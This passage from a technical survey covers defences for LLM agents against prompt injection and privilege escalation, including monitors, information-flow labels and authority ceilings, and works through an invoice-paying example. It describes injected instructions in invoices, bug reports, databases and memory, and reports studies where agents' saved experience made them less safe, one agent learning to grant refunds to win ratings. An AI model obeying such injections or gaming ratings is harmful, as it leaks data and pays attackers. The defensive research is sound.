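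The automaton avoids some of this difficulty because it needs to react only to approvals and payments, so the agent can read mail, convert currencies and write to the supplier in any order. A reasonable compromise is to fix the order of the few steps where money moves or someone takes responsibility, and to leave the agent free between them.

Whoever writes the rules has to anticipate which sequences of calls are harmful. Five tools allow 25 sequences of two calls and 625 sequences of four, not counting differences in arguments such as amounts and recipients. No one can review them individually, so the rules have to describe general patterns.

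### Monitors that keep an agent's history

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built a monitor called SEAgent that records an agent's activity as a graph. The nodes are users, agents, tool calls and databases, and an arrow shows that information passed from one to another. Each tool, agent and database has fixed labels. For example, a tool's labels include how sensitive its action is and whether its output might contain unchecked material. A rule has three parts:

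- Goal: deny
- Path: tool A → anything → tool B
- Rule: A returns unchecked external material, and B writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity

Before each tool call, SEAgent searches the graph for a matching path. In one demonstration, a web-browsing agent from an unverified source asked a smart-lock agent to unlock the front door. The lock agent became a confused deputy because it could unlock the door and the browsing agent couldn't. SEAgent found the path from the unverified agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool and blocked the call.

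On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. When attackers hid instructions in a database that the agent searched, they succeeded in about 50% to 80% of attempts against an unprotected agent, depending on the kind of harm, and in none against SEAgent.

Ji and colleagues used different tasks to measure the effect on ordinary work. In the main comparison, SEAgent wrongly stopped only two tasks, both of which used Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. They suggest preventing this by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. The problem is worse for the invoice agent, which reads emails from outsiders and then pays them. The rule above would block every payment, but labelling the mailbox as trusted would let the forged invoice through.

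SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. For some rules, it can ask the user for approval instead of refusing the action. If the user chooses "always allow this pattern", SEAgent creates a permanent exception, and a busy user could remove much of the protection this way.

SEAgent clears the agents' contexts and its graph after each round, which begins with a user's request and ends when the agents make no more calls. Otherwise, a web search in one round and a harmless request for a photo in the next could together look like an attack. For the next round, a language model selects relevant records of earlier requests and tool results, and SEAgent rebuilds the part of the graph that led to them.

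This is a sensible way to track influence, since an email that is no longer in the agent's context can't affect what it does. But the first $9,000 payment counts towards the total whether or not its record is still in the context. If the second payment falls in a later round and the model doesn't select that record, the graph won't include the first payment. SEAgent's labels also can't change while it runs, so they can't hold a running total.

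#### Rules over a graph of events

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use a more expressive language for their monitor, FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and results, along with which earlier events may have influenced each one. It also uses facts about the organisation, such as people's roles and approvals. The rules are in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known ones. One rule reads:

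```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". FORGE blocks action a if the action sends something outside, may have been influenced by untrusted material, and may contain a secret. Other rules carry the "tainted" and "secret" labels forward through any number of steps. If an agent reads a stranger's document, summarises it, and passes the summary to a second agent that then sends an email, the email still has the "tainted" label.

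Another of the paper's rules blocks a protected call when no approval exists. For the split invoice, a similar rule might be:

```
Deny(a) :- Release(a, order, x), Released(b, order, y),
           x + y > 10000, not Approved(order).
```

This rule blocks the second $9,000 payment because the two add up to $18,000. But it compares only two payments at a time, so the agent could still make three payments of $4,000, which total $12,000, because each pair adds up to only $8,000. The rule needs the sum of all earlier payments. FORGE lets rules call outside functions, so the rule could call one that looks up this sum in the payment system.

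The monitor always produces a decision because it evaluates its rules over a finite set of facts. As the history grows, evaluation time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. Checking the rules this way is easier than answering the safety question for usage control, which concerns everything that could happen later.

Keeping the whole graph for 30 days takes more storage than keeping the automaton's two values per order, but it would let the company add a rule on day 20 and apply it to everything the agent has done since day 1. By then, the automaton would have discarded any details that its original rule didn't need.

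Palumbo and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, FORGE allowed about as few attacks as information-flow control, which restricts where data may go, and that agents completed substantially more tasks with FORGE. Their guarantee assumes that the policy expresses what the user wants, that the monitor intercepts every relevant action, and that the recorded facts are accurate.

#### Written instructions and forbidden combinations

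*VIGIL* (2026) presents a monitor for skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for an agent. A skill's written description often includes limits, such as a step that must come first or information the agent mustn't disclose. For example, an invoice skill might state that the account number must come from a directory look-up made before the payment. The monitor turns these limits into rules about the order of calls, their details, and how values move from one call to another. Operators can also add rules that cover several skills.

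In runs on office, operations and engineering tasks, VIGIL detected over 95% of violations, with a false-positive rate below 10%. Suppose an agent carries out 1,000 runs and breaks a rule in 20 of them. With a 95% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate, VIGIL would catch 19 violations but also flag 98 runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. Those false alarms might be acceptable if a flag only prompts a review, but less so if it blocks a payment.

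Bounded Agents also rejects forbidden combinations of actions, but Zhou and Zhang note that its guarantee assumes the restrictions are adequate. For example, the proof doesn't rule out two payments on one order if no restriction forbids them.

Commercial platforms offer less than these research systems. Surapani and colleagues found that the access controls Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide for agents in their clouds can restrict which tools or services an agent uses, but don't assess whether a call is safe given what the agent has already read and written.

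### Limits on combined effects

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named enforcement at the moment of each call and limits on combined effects as the two main unresolved gaps. They rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements. Only information-flow control and tokens that record where information came from provided any limits on combined effects, and their coverage was partial. Every other requirement had at least one family with substantial or complete coverage. Two of the researchers independently rated all 70 pairs of family and requirement, and at first disagreed on only nine.

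In discussing this gap, Surapani and colleagues are mainly concerned with information, not with money, which a payment system can easily add up. An assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts could work out a relationship that none of those sources discloses on its own. No mechanism in their review limits such combined use according to the task the user set. A check on each call therefore misses the problem, and the company can discover it only in a later audit.

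Database researchers have long known a simpler form of this problem. Suppose a payroll system doesn't disclose individual salaries but does give totals for groups. A user asks for the total salary of ten employees, which is $640,000, and then for the total without the manager, which is $560,000. Both queries are permitted, but subtracting the second total from the first shows that the manager earns $80,000.

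Surapani and colleagues warn that the traditional defences don't work well for agents. A database can add small random errors to its answers or check a new query against earlier ones, but these methods assume a fixed set of data and statistical questions. An agent combines emails, ledger entries and web pages by reasoning about them in ordinary language.

A company can add up payments in dollars, but no comparable unit exists for what someone could infer from a set of documents. A cruder measure is the number of emails that disclose ledger entries to each supplier. The invoice agent may need to quote an entry when it emails a supplier with a query, but forty such emails to one address would give the recipient forty entries. The mail tool could allow ten of these emails a month to each supplier and require the clerk's approval for any more.

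Surapani and colleagues suggest budgets of this kind, as well as human approval for sensitive conclusions, as directions for research. Strict limits also make agents less useful, because people use them partly to draw conclusions from several sources at once. The limit of ten emails would stop a careful agent that had found eleven real errors, and a recipient might still learn everything important from the first three.

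### Histories spread across agents and services

A monitor can add up only the actions in its own records. Suppose the agent pays the first $9,000 through the company's payment system and the second with a company card. Each service has a record of one payment below the threshold. To catch the split, the services need a shared total for the order, and they must check and update it in a single step. The card's issuer may be unable to do this. The company could then stop the agent from using the card or give the card a much lower limit.

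A similar difficulty arises within a single system when it has several agents. Palumbo and colleagues use a graph that links an earlier event to a later one only if the first may have influenced the second, for example because the same agent produced both or because one agent received a message from another. The graph therefore doesn't place all events in a single sequence. If two sub-agents each pay $9,000 toward the same purchase order without communicating, neither payment is among the other's possible causes. A rule that searches only for causes would miss the split, so it has to search all payments for that purchase order.

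Approval checks work better when they search the events that led to a call. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, those events must include an approval for the current session. An approval from an unrelated session doesn't count, even if it was given earlier that day.

Two agents can also combine their permissions to do something neither could do alone. Ji and colleagues describe this attack on phones, where one app reads a user's email credentials and passes them to another app that can access the internet. Likewise, one sub-agent might read the ledger while another sends mail. A monitor can trace the ledger entries between the two if they are passed in a message it records. If the first sub-agent instead writes them to a shared file that the monitor doesn't cover, the graph won't link the reading to the email.

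Many organisations can't yet assemble such a history. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. When several organisations are involved, they may keep logs in different formats and with different clocks, and may have no right to inspect one another's records. The clerk's company can still compare its bank and card statements with its orders each evening. It would then find the second $9,000 payment after the money had left its account, but before the agent had worked through the rest of the month's invoices.

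## What happens to data after access is granted

An extra $9,000 payment eventually appears on a bank statement, but supplier bank details can leak without changing any balance. The invoice agent needs access to those details to pay suppliers, and it needs email to query their invoices. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent email one supplier's account number to another.

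Suppose Supplier A sends an invoice with a line asking the agent to reply with Supplier B's account number. The agent is allowed to look up the number and to write to any address in the supplier directory. If the agent follows the instruction, it becomes a confused deputy without breaking any access rule.

To block the reply, the system has to keep restricting the account number after the agent has read it. Information-flow control does this by labeling each piece of data and checking the label wherever the data could leave the system or influence an important action.

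### Labels and how they combine

Dorothy Denning formalized this method using lattices in 1976. Sandhu's 1993 survey of lattice-based models covers military secrecy, integrity and the Chinese Wall policy. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies lattices to agents by giving data a confidentiality label and an integrity label. The confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read the data, and the integrity label is "untrusted" if an outsider could have tampered with it.

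The notation a ⊑ b means that label b is at least as restrictive as label a. Some labels aren't comparable, such as "only the clerk and Supplier A" and "only the clerk and Supplier B". In a lattice, any two labels still have a join, written a ⊔ b, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Anything computed from several inputs gets the join of their labels:

label(output) = label(input₁) ⊔ label(input₂) ⊔ …

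When labels list permitted readers, their join is the intersection of those lists, because only someone allowed to read every input may read the result. For integrity labels, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted.

| Text | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's instructions | clerk, manager, Suppliers A and B | trusted |
| Supplier A's bank details | clerk, manager, Supplier A | trusted |
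| Supplier B's bank details | clerk, manager, Supplier B | trusted |
| Supplier A's email | clerk, Supplier A | untrusted |
| Anything based on all four | clerk | untrusted |

The company then needs two checks. The mail tool sends a message only if every recipient is permitted to read it, and the payment tool accepts only trusted requests. The mail check blocks the reply to Supplier A, whether or not the model detected the attack.

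### How labels spread

In an ordinary program, a system can track which variables depend on which others. A language model processes its context as one stream of text, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced a given word of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore notes that it is difficult to decide which parts of a context to label separately. The cautious approach is to give every output the join of all the labels in the context.

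This approach is nearly unusable for the invoice agent. The first email it reads on day 1 makes its context untrusted, so it can't release a payment for the rest of the month. Once it has looked up the bank details of two suppliers, it can't write to either of them, even to say a payment is on its way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for this problem, in which every piece of data has every label and the labels can no longer be used to tell data apart.

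Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo and GPT-4o to measure how flow checks affect task completion. The agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without flow checks, and 37.5% with a single label for the whole context and checks on each tool call.

Starting a new session for each invoice would help with confidentiality, because each context would contain only one supplier's details. It wouldn't help with integrity, since the invoice itself is untrusted. Another approach, which Costa and colleagues describe but don't use, is to find the messages that influenced an answer and regenerate the answer from those alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each source. The company would then have to decide how much information about an account number to allow in an output.

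### Hiding text from the model that plans

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps the context's label low by excluding restricted text from the context. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the context's, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the task requires interpreting the text, the planning model can send it to a quarantined model, which has no tools.

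For an invoice, the steps could be:

1. The agent reads an email. FIDES stores the untrusted body in a variable.
2. The planning model asks the quarantined model which of the company's 40 suppliers sent the invoice. The quarantined model must choose a name from the list.
3. The planning model reads the answer. FIDES labels it untrusted, but also records that it could only be one of 40 values.
4. The company's policy accepts such limited answers, so the agent can look up the account number and the open order, and prepare the payment.

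The sender can still influence which supplier the agent pays, but can't supply a new account number or give the planning model an instruction. A choice among 40 names carries at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits, far too few for a sentence. One weakness is that joining two such labels produces the same label, so the label doesn't show whether the context contains one limited answer or a hundred.

The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when nobody attacked them. The last row counts successful attacks in a separate test, excluding cases that Costa and colleagues thought AgentDojo had scored incorrectly or that did no real harm.

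| | No flow checks | One label for the context | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

Both designs with checks stopped every attack, but FIDES let agents do more work. It did worse on travel tasks, where many tools accept untrusted requests as long as no confidential data leaves, and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. The tests left out the limited answers in steps 2 to 4, so they don't show how well that part works.

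Many of the remaining banking failures were intentional. Some tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Results under attack can also make a defence seem more obstructive than it is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examines a bill-paying task in which the injected text replaced the information needed to pay, so no agent could have completed it.

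Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives an example in which a public bug report contains instructions for an agent to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so makes its context private, so the framework blocks the public comment. The framework treats unlabeled tools as trusted and public, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Microsoft is asking developers whether the default should be stricter.

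FIDES also doesn't stop every leak. Someone who can see which tools an agent calls may learn something about a secret from the agent's choices, even if no call contains it. For example, a supplier might infer from a visit to its website that the company has an unpaid order. Costa and colleagues consider this limited leak acceptable because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent reads a secret. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that such leaks can be made efficient, and it offers a stronger formal guarantee that also covers an agent's choices.

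### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. A privileged model sees the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete Python program before any tool returns data. For one invoice, a simplified program might be:

```
email   = read_mail("invoices")
claim   = quarantined_model("Which supplier and order?", email)
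order   = read_ledger(claim.order)
account = look_up_account(claim.supplier)
if order.is_open:
    prepare_payment(account, order.amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records which values depend on which others. A forged email can change the supplier's name, or determine whether the last line runs, but it can't add a line that emails bank details to a stranger. Before each tool call, the interpreter also checks the values against a policy, which could require, for example, that the account number come from the supplier directory.

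A simple lattice can't express that requirement. The look-up used a name from an untrusted email, so under the join rule the account number is untrusted too, even though it came from the directory. CaMeL instead records where each value came from and who may receive it. As Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA*, the drawback is that security then depends on somebody writing a correct policy for every tool.

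Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than filtering tools or marking untrusted text, with a fairly small drop in completed tasks. However, they found that its protection can fail when one CaMeL agent delegates to another.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent queried a database, an orchestrating agent summarised the result, and a third agent sent messages. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated the instruction as data and kept to their plans. But the orchestrating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

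Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so the receiving planner reads only the instructions. In their multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with separate channels. The last improvement is small because the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap that separate channels close, not because the gap is hard to exploit. The tests had no policies on values, so they don't show what happens when an attacker supplies a false account number without changing the plan. Agents completed fewer tasks with separate channels, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

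*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the separation by letting a sub-agent that has read untrusted text still call tools, but only those its current label permits. For example, an invoice sub-agent could look something up in response to an email, but not release a payment.

### Who may lower a label

An invoice agent can't do its job without some exceptions to the rules against acting on untrusted data and disclosing restricted data. Zhou and Zhang distinguish two kinds. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, as when an emailed invoice leads to a payment. Declassification releases restricted data, as when the agent quotes a ledger entry to a supplier.

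Ordinary software can handle some endorsements, such as accepting an emailed account number that matches the supplier directory. Someone with authority over the data should decide whether to release it. The clerk might let the agent quote an entry about Supplier A's order to Supplier A, but she shouldn't be able to release Supplier B's bank details just because an email asks for them.

As with sensitivity labels, the model that read the email shouldn't be able to lower a label. Passing the text through a quarantined model doesn't help either, because its summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted. Costa and colleagues mention raising a document's label after a detector finds no injection, but warn that relying on fallible detectors weakens the guarantee.

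A short answer can also give its source too much authority. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that queries a source about whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer is a single bit, but it determines whether confidential data leaves the company. FIDES's limits on answers therefore restrict what an attacker can communicate but don't establish that the source had the right to decide.

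In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a separate reasoning engine that redacts or summarises information instead of simply refusing to share it. In their example, a senior manager gets a detailed summary of a financial report, while a junior analyst gets an overview without the sensitive figures. Under the join rule, the overview has the same label as the report, so the engine must lower that label to send the overview to the analyst. This requires a lot of trust in an engine that Li and colleagues haven't yet built or tested. A program that deletes specified fields is less flexible but much easier to check.

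In Microsoft's version of FIDES, a person can approve a call that the framework blocked. The approval request names the tool and the label that caused the block, but Microsoft acknowledges that this doesn't fully explain the reason. For the invoice agent, the clerk would need to see the recipient and the exact text. If she gets forty such requests a day, she may start approving them without reading them.

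### A monitor for the context and the memory

Usage control needs a monitor to govern data that a provider has already handed over, and Park and Sandhu left the design of that monitor to others. Akaichi and Kirrane describe a data consumer as someone who receives a copy of the data with a policy for its use. But the consumer may control the computer that is supposed to enforce the policy.

When the recipient is an agent, the software around the model can act as this monitor. The model gets a document's contents from the context that the software assembles for each call, so the software can check the labels and the clerk's grant each time and leave out anything the agent may no longer use.

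This works only if the agent can't get around the software, for example by running a script that reads the memory files directly. An outside company that hosts the model receives a copy of the context with each call. The clerk's company can limit what it sends, but must rely on a contract to restrict what the host does with that copy.

Persistent memory needs the same protection, because an attack saved there can take effect later. Girrens and Wang describe an agent that saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. The invoice contains a thief's account number and a hidden instruction. If the planner reads the saved invoice on Tuesday, the instruction could change the plan. Even if the planner never reads it, the agent could still send money to the thief's account.

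Their system, SPA, saves each result as three separate records: the value, its label, and a description. On Tuesday, the planner receives only the description and writes a complete plan. SPA then works out the label of every value in the plan before any tool runs. The account number still has its "untrusted" label from Monday, so SPA rejects a plan that passes it to a payment tool requiring trusted input, and would do so even if the invoice were legitimate.

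Girrens and Wang tested this on AgentDojo and on a version that splits each task into several requests. The planner was GPT-5.4-nano, a small model.

| Test | Flow checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request | on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

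Most of the protection came from planning before reading. Adding the flow checks prevented very few more attacks and lowered task completion by about 24 to 27 percentage points. This comparison may undervalue the checks, because the benchmark mostly tests injected instructions, not false values saved in memory and used later. Girrens and Wang also found that showing saved values to later planners raised the attack rate only from 0.3% to 0.6%, but they regard the attack as a weak test of delayed injection.

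Hiding the saved values didn't prevent their reuse. When an earlier request had saved the result that a later one needed, the plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without flow checks and 89.9% with them. The main obstacle was getting permission to act on the data. Girrens and Wang suggest labels for individual fields, separate requirements for each tool argument, and endorsement after an explicit check.

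### Withdrawing access to something already read

Suppose the company stops buying from Supplier B on day 12 and withdraws the agent's access to that supplier's records. The ledger can refuse further requests at once, but the agent may already have copies:

| Where the information is | What the company can still do |
|---|---|
| Ledger or directory | refuse further reads |
| Agent's context | leave it out of the next call |
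| Agent's memory | delete it or stop retrieving it |
| A summary based on several sources | delete the summary and write a new one from the other sources |
| An email waiting to go out | cancel the email |
| Another supplier's mailbox | ask the supplier to delete it |

The system should check permission for saved items before it ranks them by usefulness. A memory system could instead lower a withdrawn item's score, but a sufficiently relevant item might still reach the model. *Authority Before Utility* (Shu, 2026) compared the two methods on questions about information that users had changed or deleted. None of the outdated values appeared in answers when the system removed withdrawn items completely, compared with about 29% when it only lowered their scores. Removal didn't make the model worse at recalling current information, as 91.9% of current values appeared in answers with removal and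 89.5% with lowered scores.

The difference is large, but the evidence is limited. Shu used one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, and ran this test after finding flaws in the one he had planned. The benchmark also gave the system a record of which items were out of date, which someone at a company would have to keep correct.

Summaries are harder to handle because they may not name their sources. Suppose on day 6 the agent read both suppliers' contracts and saved the note "B gives a discount for early payment, but A does not". Deleting Supplier B's contract leaves the note in place. If the system recorded which documents the note came from, it can delete the note and write another from Supplier A's contract. If it kept only the combined label, such as "clerk only", it can't tell that the note came partly from Supplier B's contract. The system therefore needs a list of sources as well as a label.

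The same problem affects the agent's context. Anything the model wrote after reading the contract on day 6 may depend on it, so removing only the contract may leave parts of it in later messages. The cautious solution is to restart from just before the agent read the contract and restore facts such as completed payments from the payment system. For a session that has run since day 1, this would discard almost a week of work. With a separate session for each supplier, the company would lose only the work on Supplier B.

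Neither method can recall a sent email. GAAP, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. With a similar record, the clerk could at least see which suppliers had received the information and ask them to delete it.

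## Whether a grant survives a change in the agent

An agent can change while its permissions stay the same. Suppose the company moves the invoice agent to another provider's model on day 12, and on day 15 adds a tool that can send data to any website. The agent keeps its account name, its credential and the clerk's 30-day grant.

In RBAC, neither change affects the agent's permissions, because role assignments refer to the user by name. Employees also pick up new habits over a month, and nobody renews their permissions each time. Shajari notes that companies can tolerate this because access control is only one of their safeguards. Employees also have supervisors, professional obligations and jobs to lose. A company can require separate approvals for an agent too, but it can't rely on the agent to fear dismissal.

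### What a name establishes

More than one agent can have the same name. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) notes that if someone copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies contain the same identifier. Either copy of the invoice agent could then use the October grant. *SoulAuth* (2026), an identity system for people and long-lived agents, can record that events before and after a move to new software belong to one identity, but it doesn't try to determine whether the agent still has "the same mind".

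A service can check an agent's configuration as well as its name. In *Anumati* (2026), a protocol for recording an agent's consent to a service's rules, each record includes a fingerprint of the agent, a short code computed from the model's identifier, the list of tools, and settings such as the standing instructions. If the fingerprint changes, the service reassesses the earlier consent. This would detect the changes on days 12 and 15, but probably not a new entry in the agent's memory, which isn't among the listed inputs. It could also miss a model update if the provider kept the same identifier.

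### How memory and skills change behaviour

Many agents learn without any change to the model. Their software saves notes from past tasks and later adds the relevant ones to the model's input. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether harmless experience could make agents less safe. Seven models received harmful requests to carry out in a browser, both with and without notes from ordinary web tasks. All seven complied more often when they had the notes. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's compliance rate rose from 17% to 23%, and GPT-4o's from 37% to 50%.

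Longer input doesn't explain the increase. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 17% and 38%. The notes described how to complete tasks but not when to decline them. Notes about refusing harmful requests reduced the problem, but the agents also refused some harmless requests.

The effect can be much larger. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent that initially refused 99.4% of harmful requests. After it had saved strategies from ordinary programming tasks, it refused only 54.4%. Telling it to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

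In a simulated customer-service job, another agent's behaviour was stable at first, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions at each point, so the exact timing may not mean much. The invoice agent could similarly learn to skip the ledger check if suppliers thanked it for paying without one.

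Agents can also write their own skills. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, describe a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone in a new session asks only for the standard scripts. The agent follows the saved skill and leaks the files.

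To measure this, Mao and colleagues cleared everything between tasks except the agent's skills. They tried 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a final session of only harmless tasks. On average, the agents caused harm in 13.1% of those final tasks, compared with 1.5% when all the earlier tasks had also been harmless. All the agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the rates could be quite different for other models.

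Harmless experience rarely caused harm on harmless tasks, but in the tests by Zhao and colleagues it made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests. Both results matter for the invoice agent because a forged invoice can arrive among ordinary ones. By day 20, the agent's notes may have changed how it responds to a forgery, even if its model and tools are still the ones the clerk approved on day 1.

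### A ceiling and a list of permitted changes

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose formal rules for deciding whether an old grant still applies. They define the subject as the model together with the software around it, including its instructions, memory, skills and tools. They prove what follows from the rules but haven't measured how the rules work in practice.

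Each grant has three fixed parts:

- The effect ceiling, B, is the set of all effects the agent may ever cause under the grant. An effect is something that happens outside the agent, such as a payment to a particular account.
- The initial active authority, P₀ ⊆ B, is the part of the ceiling that the agent may use at the start.
- The transition envelope is a list of the kinds of change that the grant may survive.

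This example excludes the large payments that need the manager's approval. The clerk might set a ceiling that lets the agent read mail and the ledger, write to suppliers, and release payments of up to $10,000 to accounts in the supplier directory. At first, the agent can release payments of only up to $1,000. Her list of permitted changes includes new facts about suppliers in the agent's memory and minor model updates from the same provider.

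As the work proceeds, the software may propose a different level of active authority. A reduction is always acceptable, but any other change requires evidence of a kind that the grant specifies. In both cases, a monitor outside the agent's control computes

active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

If the software proposes payments of up to $20,000, the agent can pay at most $10,000. Only a new grant from the clerk can change B.

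The monitor also keeps a record of every change since the grant began. If any change is not on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action. Undoing the change doesn't help, because it remains in the record.

### Applying both tests to days 12 and 15

The two tests are independent, so there are four possible results:

| | All effects within the ceiling | Some effect outside the ceiling |
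|---|---|---|
| Change is on the list | the grant continues | the grant continues, but the agent can't cause that effect |
| Change is not on the list | the monitor suspends the grant (day 12) | the monitor suspends the grant (day 15) |

On day 12, the new model has the same tools as the old one, so it can cause the same effects and passes the ceiling test. But a change of provider isn't on the clerk's list, so the monitor suspends the grant. This is the central case for Zhang and Zhang. The new model may stay within every limit and still not be the agent the clerk approved. She could try it on some old invoices and then issue a new grant with the same ceiling. Meanwhile, Shajari's version numbers could block any earlier-approved payments still in the queue.

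On day 15, the agent fails both tests under the new grant because new tools aren't on the list and sending data to any website is outside the ceiling. If the clerk had put new tools on the list, the grant would have continued. The agent would then have had the tool but couldn't have used it, because the intersection with B would have excluded the new effect.

### Why changes can't take the agent past the ceiling

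Zhang and Zhang prove a non-amplification theorem. However often an agent changes, every protected effect it causes lies within a ceiling that the user issued. The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The agent can cause a protected effect only through an action that the monitor has checked and allowed.
2. An action has no protected effects beyond those in the request that the monitor checked.
3. All active authority, including any that the agent delegates to sub-agents, lies within a user-issued ceiling.
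4. The agent can't alter the monitor.

Suppose the agent asks to pay a supplier $800. By the first assumption, the payment has to go through the monitor. Let Req be the set of effects in the request, Eff the set of effects that actually occur, and P the agent's active authority. The second assumption gives Eff ⊆ Req. The monitor allows the action only if Req ⊆ P, and the third assumption gives P ⊆ B. Together, these steps give

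Eff ⊆ Req ⊆ P ⊆ B

By the fourth assumption, the monitor carries out its checks. The same argument applies to each later action and to sub-agents, whose authority can only stay the same or narrow. No step of the proof depends on the agent's model or memory, so changing either can't invalidate the proof unless the change also violates an assumption.

The second assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which a coding agent's software loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then asks to run a local test, which its grant allows, but the test's output goes to an outside server. The monitor applies its rules correctly to an outdated description of the agent, so the agent can repeat the leak indefinitely. If the invoice agent's software loaded the day 15 tool this way, a request to read the ledger might also send the entries to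 a website.

Even when all four assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't prove that an action serves the user. For example, an $800 payment on a forged invoice can be within the ceiling. The theorem also doesn't rule out leaks through combinations of permitted effects, such as emailing one supplier's bank details to another, so the company still needs information-flow control.

The ceiling also doesn't limit totals. Zhang and Zhang check a budget separately, but in their detailed model it counts actions, not dollars, so the company would still need a running balance to enforce its $50,000 cap.

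### Evidence that the agent produces itself

A company might want to give an agent more authority as it proves reliable. It could let the invoice agent make larger payments after 50 small ones without a complaint. But both the agent and an attacker could influence that record. The agent could pay the easy invoices first and put off the doubtful ones, or an attacker could send 50 genuine small invoices before a large forged one.

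If such a record could raise the ceiling to $20,000 and later to $50,000, the real limit would be $50,000 from the start, because an attacker who controlled the agent could work up to it. With a fixed ceiling, misleading evidence can raise the agent's limit from $1,000 to at most $10,000, which the clerk has already accepted as the maximum. Zhang and Zhang therefore allow evidence from the agent to adjust its authority below the ceiling, where it can reduce accidents, but never to raise the ceiling.

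A lower limit can also be secure if raising it requires something the agent can't produce. Suppose the agent can't release more than $1,000 until the clerk has compared its payments with the bank statement and signed off on them. Until she signs, even an agent under an attacker's control can't make larger payments unless it can forge her signature. The agent's own report can't replace her check. *ADF-EA* (2026), a system that checks whether agents' actions took effect, similarly doesn't accept an agent's claim of success when the effect is missing.

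An agent that has earned more authority tends to keep it, because the old evidence still counts. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing authority that the agent hasn't used for some time. This reduces the damage from accidents but not the maximum damage an attacker could do, since the agent can earn the authority back in the same way.

### A new phase of the same task

The authority an agent needs can also change when the agent doesn't. Suppose the invoice agent spends the first 20 days matching invoices with orders and the last ten paying them. On day 21 it has the same model, memory and tools, but it needs to release payments for the first time. A system that checked only for changes in the agent would miss this new need. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that moves from testing a program to publishing it.

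They define the need at each step as the collection of all sets of effects that would let the agent complete the step. There may be no smallest set. If the agent can confirm an order either by reading the ledger or by emailing the purchasing department, then each of {read ledger} and {send mail} is enough on its own, and neither contains the other.

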